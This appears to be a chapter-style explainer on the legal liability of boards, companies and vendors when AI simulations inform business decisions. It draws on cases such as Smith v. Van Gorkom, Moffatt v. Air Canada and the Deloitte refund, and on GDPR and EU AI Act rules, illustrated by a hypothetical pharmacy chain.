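Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, apply the *business judgement rule*. They presume that board members informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision would benefit the company. The court won't ask whether the decision was wise unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, for example by proving a conflict of interest.

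The rule exists because shareholders want boards to take risks. Suppose a new product has a 40% chance of earning $10 million and a 60% chance of losing $4 million. On average it earns 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = $1.6 million, so shareholders who own many companies would want the board to launch it. Board members who had to pay for failures themselves would probably refuse.

The protection depends on the board informing itself first. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found board members grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had no written study of the company's value. Delaware then allowed companies to adopt charter clauses that free board members from paying damages for carelessness, and many large companies have done so. To win damages from board members at those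 companies, a shareholder must prove something worse, such as disloyalty or bad faith.

The UK has no business judgement rule in statute, although its courts are also reluctant to second-guess commercial decisions. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires board members to exercise independent judgement, so they may take advice but can't just adopt it. Section 174 requires them to act with the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge expected in that role. The standard is higher for someone who knows more, so a former data scientist on the pharmacy's board would have to ask better questions about the simulation than her colleagues.

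In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Australia's Federal Court held that board members had to read and understand their company's accounts themselves. The board of the property group Centro had approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and outside auditors had missed the mistake too, but the court found that the board members already knew enough about the debts to notice it. The painkiller forecast is a harder case, because reading the file carefully would have revealed nothing.

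The same court considered AI in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about the casino company Star Entertainment. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first Australian case to discuss how boards use AI. Justice Lee saw "nothing objectionable" in using AI tools to help with board papers (reported in Institute of Directors, *AI in the boardroom*, 2026). But he called analysing and understanding management's information "a core function of a board" (quoted in AICD, *AI and board reporting*).

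His remarks on AI are guidance rather than a ruling, because the claims concerned money-laundering risks. The court found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had broken their duty of care by failing to tell the board about these risks and to act on them. It dismissed every claim against the non-executive board members, according to Mallesons' *Oversight Annual digest of cases against directors commenced or concluded in 2025* (2026). By analogy, a senior manager who knows that a simulation fails for some customers and doesn't tell the board may be in more legal danger than the board.

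### Can an AI system be a board's adviser?

No board can check everything itself, so company law lets it rely on others. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*), board members are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on "any other person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

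Section 141(e) was plainly written for human advisers. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, considers three ways to treat an AI system. First, it could be a tool like a spreadsheet, in which case the decision is the board's own and the board only has to make sure that the tool is good enough and used properly. Second, it could be an adviser like those in section 141(e). Third, it could be neither, which is the view Langenbucher prefers.

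Langenbucher's reason is that the law expects board members to think about advice and question it. A board member can ask a human expert why she expects customers to stay, and whether she has allowed for a new supermarket across the road. A language model can also produce answers to such questions, but Langenbucher doesn't regard this as a real conversation. Even a system that lists the variables behind its forecast may not give the causal explanation the board member wants, and any error may lie in something the list leaves out.

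Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, argue that AI isn't a "person" under Delaware's rule, so a board has to rely on the people who use the system and check its output. The National Law Review raises the same doubt about California, whose statute protects reliance only on certain kinds of people, such as officers, lawyers and accountants. Boards don't have to become AI experts themselves, because they can rely on managers and outside specialists for that knowledge (*Board Oversight of AI*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

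A weakness of this solution is that a board might get more protection from an employee who checked nothing than from an outside specialist whom it chose carelessly. Suppose an analyst at the pharmacy chain copies the simulation's forecast into a report for the board. The board is then relying on an employee, and section 141(e) sets out its tests of expertise and careful selection only for the "other person" from outside. Good faith is the main limit, because a board that knew the analyst had only copied the figure would find it hard to claim that it had relied on her judgement.

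German courts ask more of the board. In a case Langenbucher describes, a company's executives followed a strategy for raising capital suggested by a member of the supervisory board, whose law firm also worked on it. The strategy turned out to be illegal. The court rejected the executives' defence that they had trusted the lawyers, and said board members must use their own knowledge to check whether an expert's opinion is plausible. This check also has limits, since the painkiller forecast would probably have passed it because a total loss of 3% was plausible and correct.

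Australian law presumes that a board member's reliance on advice from certain people was reasonable if the member acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently. The law firm Holding Redlich thinks that information taken directly from AI is unlikely to count as expert advice under this rule, according to the French-Australian chamber of commerce, FACCI. It also advises boards to watch for employees and advisers who used AI to prepare their material. Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales has warned that several of the usual protections may be unavailable once AI has played a prominent part in a decision, Better Boards reports. One of these is Australia's business judgement rule, which the law firm Corrs says requires a conscious decision. The rule may therefore not protect a board that lets a forecast through in a thick bundle of papers without discussing it.

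Scholars disagree about how much AI should change the law. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that courts defer to boards because boards exercise judgement, and should stop when an AI system has replaced that judgement. They compare AI with advisers who have a conflict of interest. In the Del Monte case, a Delaware court faulted board members for relying on such financial advisers without questioning them properly. An AI vendor's commercial interests may also differ from its client's. Montagnani and Passador add that a board might one day breach its duty by not using AI, if it becomes standard for analysing risk.

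That is mainly an argument about what courts should do. At present, a board that discusses a forecast, asks how the company tested it and records its reasons is in a strong position, even if the forecast proves wrong. The kind of decision also matters because, as Langenbucher notes, the law allows intuition in business judgements but not in compliance. The pharmacy's board can therefore take a chance on a $4 painkiller, but not on whether the label is legal.

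### When the board never sees the decision

In a large chain, the decision on the painkiller switch would never reach the board. Board members would have to answer for how they supervised the company's use of simulations. Delaware law makes them responsible for this under a duty of oversight, called the *Caremark* duty after a court case.

Board members break this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Ordinary carelessness doesn't breach the duty. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI leaves this standard unchanged but affects how a board proves its good faith. Useful evidence would include minutes of real discussions, regular tests of the system and clear rules about who reports its failures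 to whom.

AI can also hide the warnings that the duty depends on. Suppose the pharmacy chain uses AI to sort customers' complaints, and the number of reports about confusing dosage labels falls from 40 a month to 5. If poison centres receive more calls about the same product over those months, the sorting system may be discarding complaints. Matera thinks a court could infer bad faith if a board receives such signs and does nothing. A board isn't liable merely because the software failed to produce a warning.

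Delaware courts examine oversight more closely when the risk is critical to the business. For a pharmacy, medicine safety is clearly critical, but the price of one painkiller probably isn't. Some oversight duties also apply to officers within their own areas of work, so a head of medicines could face a claim that a board member would not. It is uncertain how courts will apply these rules to AI. In *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

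All these duties protect the company and, through it, the shareholders. Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act requires board members to consider relationships with customers, but they owe that duty to the company, so a customer can't sue them for breaking it.

### Decisions about particular people

Data protection law gives rights directly to people when a company makes decisions about them individually. Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human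 intervene.

Because these protections apply only to "solely" automated decisions, a company can argue that they don't cover decisions a manager has signed. Wilson and colleagues point out that many AI systems involve a person at some stage, so the people affected may not be protected.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by saying that it only supplied a recommendation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, since the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank might be unable to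 explain the score.

The ruling could affect vendors of digital twins. Suppose a vendor scores the pharmacy chain's customers on how likely they are to stop buying, and the chain offers credit for expensive medicines only to customers with high scores. If the chain nearly always follows the scores, the vendor may be legally considered to have made the decision, even though it never speaks to a customer. The court didn't say how often a person must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive.

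The UK changed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on this took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. A manager who approves 220 names with one click would struggle to show meaningful involvement. But the Act also makes automated decisions easier to use, because companies may now make most of them if they tell people, let them object and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information, which painkiller purchases may reveal.

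None of this covers the painkiller switch, which was a decision about a product. Choosing who gets a discount coupon is a decision about individuals, but a court would probably not treat a $2 coupon like a loan. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of its rules. A customer might therefore have a claim if the chain had unlawfully used her purchase data to build a twin, but not because it switched her painkiller.

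### Supervision under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human supervision, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider, the firm that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires companies that use such a system to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

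These articles require much of what the category manager lacked, but they don't yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them in a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices.

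Even then, most simulated customers will fall outside them. Annex III lists uses that can seriously affect a person's safety or rights, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and decisions on public benefits. Choosing a package or predicting how many people will buy a painkiller isn't on the list. The same software could be covered if the company also used its digital twins to rank job applicants, for example.

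Some of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, whatever the system's risk category. One forbids AI that exploits people's age, disability or social and economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A company might break this rule if it used a simulation to find the best moment to frighten poor customers in pain into buying, but an ordinary price rise wouldn't break it. The Act provides no right to damages, so a customer who thinks a company has broken it can complain to a regulator but has to base any claim for money on another law.

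### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI's statements concerns a bereavement fare. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to another page of the website, which stated the policy correctly.

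In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal found all five and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

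Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He said that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

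The decision applied an existing rule to a new kind of website, and it has little formal weight. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and isn't a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem rather superficial. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the decision leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

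The case is also about a company's statements to its customers, not the advice it gets from software. If the pharmacy's chatbot promised that the $2 packet would stay on sale until December, and a customer lost money by relying on this, she could make a similar argument. The 220 customers never saw the forecast, so they can't say they relied on it.

### What can a client recover from its vendor?

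The chain relied on the forecast, but its rights against the vendor depend mostly on their contract. If the vendor promised 95% agreement with past survey answers and delivered it, the vendor may not have breached the contract, even though the sales forecast was wrong. A contract that promised a stated accuracy for poor customers in a back-test would protect the chain better.

Contracts can also limit what the vendor pays. Suppose a vendor charges $200,000 a year, limits its liability to one year's fees and excludes lost profits. The chain drops a product because of a faulty forecast, loses $900,000 in profit and spends $50,000 on new shelf labels. If the vendor broke the contract and both clauses are valid, the chain recovers only the $50,000 cost of the labels. Without the exclusion for lost profits, it would recover $200,000, the most the liability limit allows.

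Courts enforce many such clauses between businesses, but not all. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and any limit on its liability for other losses from negligence has to be reasonable. A vendor that lied about its tests would also find it hard to rely on a disclaimer.

One such dispute ended without a court case when Deloitte Australia gave a refund. The Australian government's employment department had hired the firm in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. According to the Associated Press (2025), the firm's report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited research that didn't exist. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher who alerted the media, found up to 20 errors.

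According to letters it released, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of A$97,587.11 because that payment depended on a report of professional quality, and because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it acknowledged that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that nobody had told it this when Deloitte apologised.

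CFO Dive confirmed that Deloitte repaid over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte corrected the report but stood by its findings and recommendations. The refund shows that a client can get some money back when AI-assisted work is below the agreed standard, at least if the client is a government and the errors are public. It doesn't establish a legal rule, because no court decided what Deloitte owed. It also doesn't show what would have happened if the recommendations had been wrong and the department had lost money by following them. Deloitte's letter carried a notice that a professional standards scheme limits its liability, so the scheme might have capped the payment on a larger claim.

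People who have no contract with the vendor need another legal basis for a claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in some complicated cases they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

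The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the chain's lost profits or the extra $2 a customer pays, and companies can't claim under it. Information isn't a product under the directive's preamble, and a vendor could argue that a forecast is only information. A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people claim for harm caused by AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. Wilson and colleagues note that it would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies another reason to say that a human was involved.

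### Claims after the painkiller switch

The chain now earns $7,640 a month more than before, and this greatly affects who can sue.

| Who claims | Against whom | Possible ground | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Board members | Careless decision or bad-faith oversight | Very poor, since the company made money |
| The 220 poor customers | The chain | Loss of a cheap medicine | Very poor, since shops may normally stop selling a product |
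| A customer who relied on a false promise | The chain | Misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Fair, if she can prove a loss |
| A customer harmed by a misleading label | The chain or the manufacturer | Defective product or negligence | Often good |
| The chain | The vendor | Breach of contract or misrepresentation | Poor, since the total forecast was right |

Shareholders would have a reason to sue only if the switch had gone badly, for example if customers had taken their prescriptions elsewhere and the chain had lost $5 million. In Delaware, shareholders would normally sue on the company's behalf, and any money recovered would go to the company. They would have to overcome the business judgement rule or prove bad faith, and the chain's charter might rule out damages for carelessness. Investors could have a separate claim if the company had misled them about how well the simulation worked,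 which is closer to what Zillow's shareholders allege.

The main legal obstacle for customers on low incomes is that a shop normally has no duty to keep selling a cheap product. In the UK, for example, poverty isn't a protected characteristic under the Equality Act. Customers who do have a protected characteristic, such as a disability, could claim indirect discrimination if the switch put them at a particular disadvantage, and the chain would then have to justify it. Competition law could help if rival pharmacies had shared confidential data to set prices, as landlords using RealPage's software allegedly did, but this chain acted alone.

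The label is different because a dangerous product breaches a duty to the people who use it. Under the EU directive, a chain that sells a medicine under its own name counts as the manufacturer. If the label led a customer to take twice the safe dose, she could claim from the chain without showing who wrote the label or whether it had passed a simulation. The chain could then try to recover the money from the vendor, subject to their contract.

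The vendor faces little legal risk from the painkiller forecast itself. The forecast was wrong about 160 poor customers, but the chain lost no money from the error, so a court can't award it damages. If the vendor had hidden a failed back-test, the chain might be able to cancel the contract or get its fee back.

The chain could discipline the category manager for approving the switch carelessly, though it has no obvious reason to. She probably isn't an officer of the company, so most of the duties described above don't apply to her. Her signature matters mainly as evidence that a person made the decision, which helps the company.

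If each of the 9,700 remaining buyers buys one packet a month, together they pay $232,800 a year more than before, and nobody has to return any of it. Nobody has to compensate the woman who lies awake with a bad back either, even if the chain knew beforehand that she would stop buying. A law could change this by requiring pharmacies to stock a cheap version of basic medicines, and it would apply whether a manager or a simulation had recommended dropping the packet.
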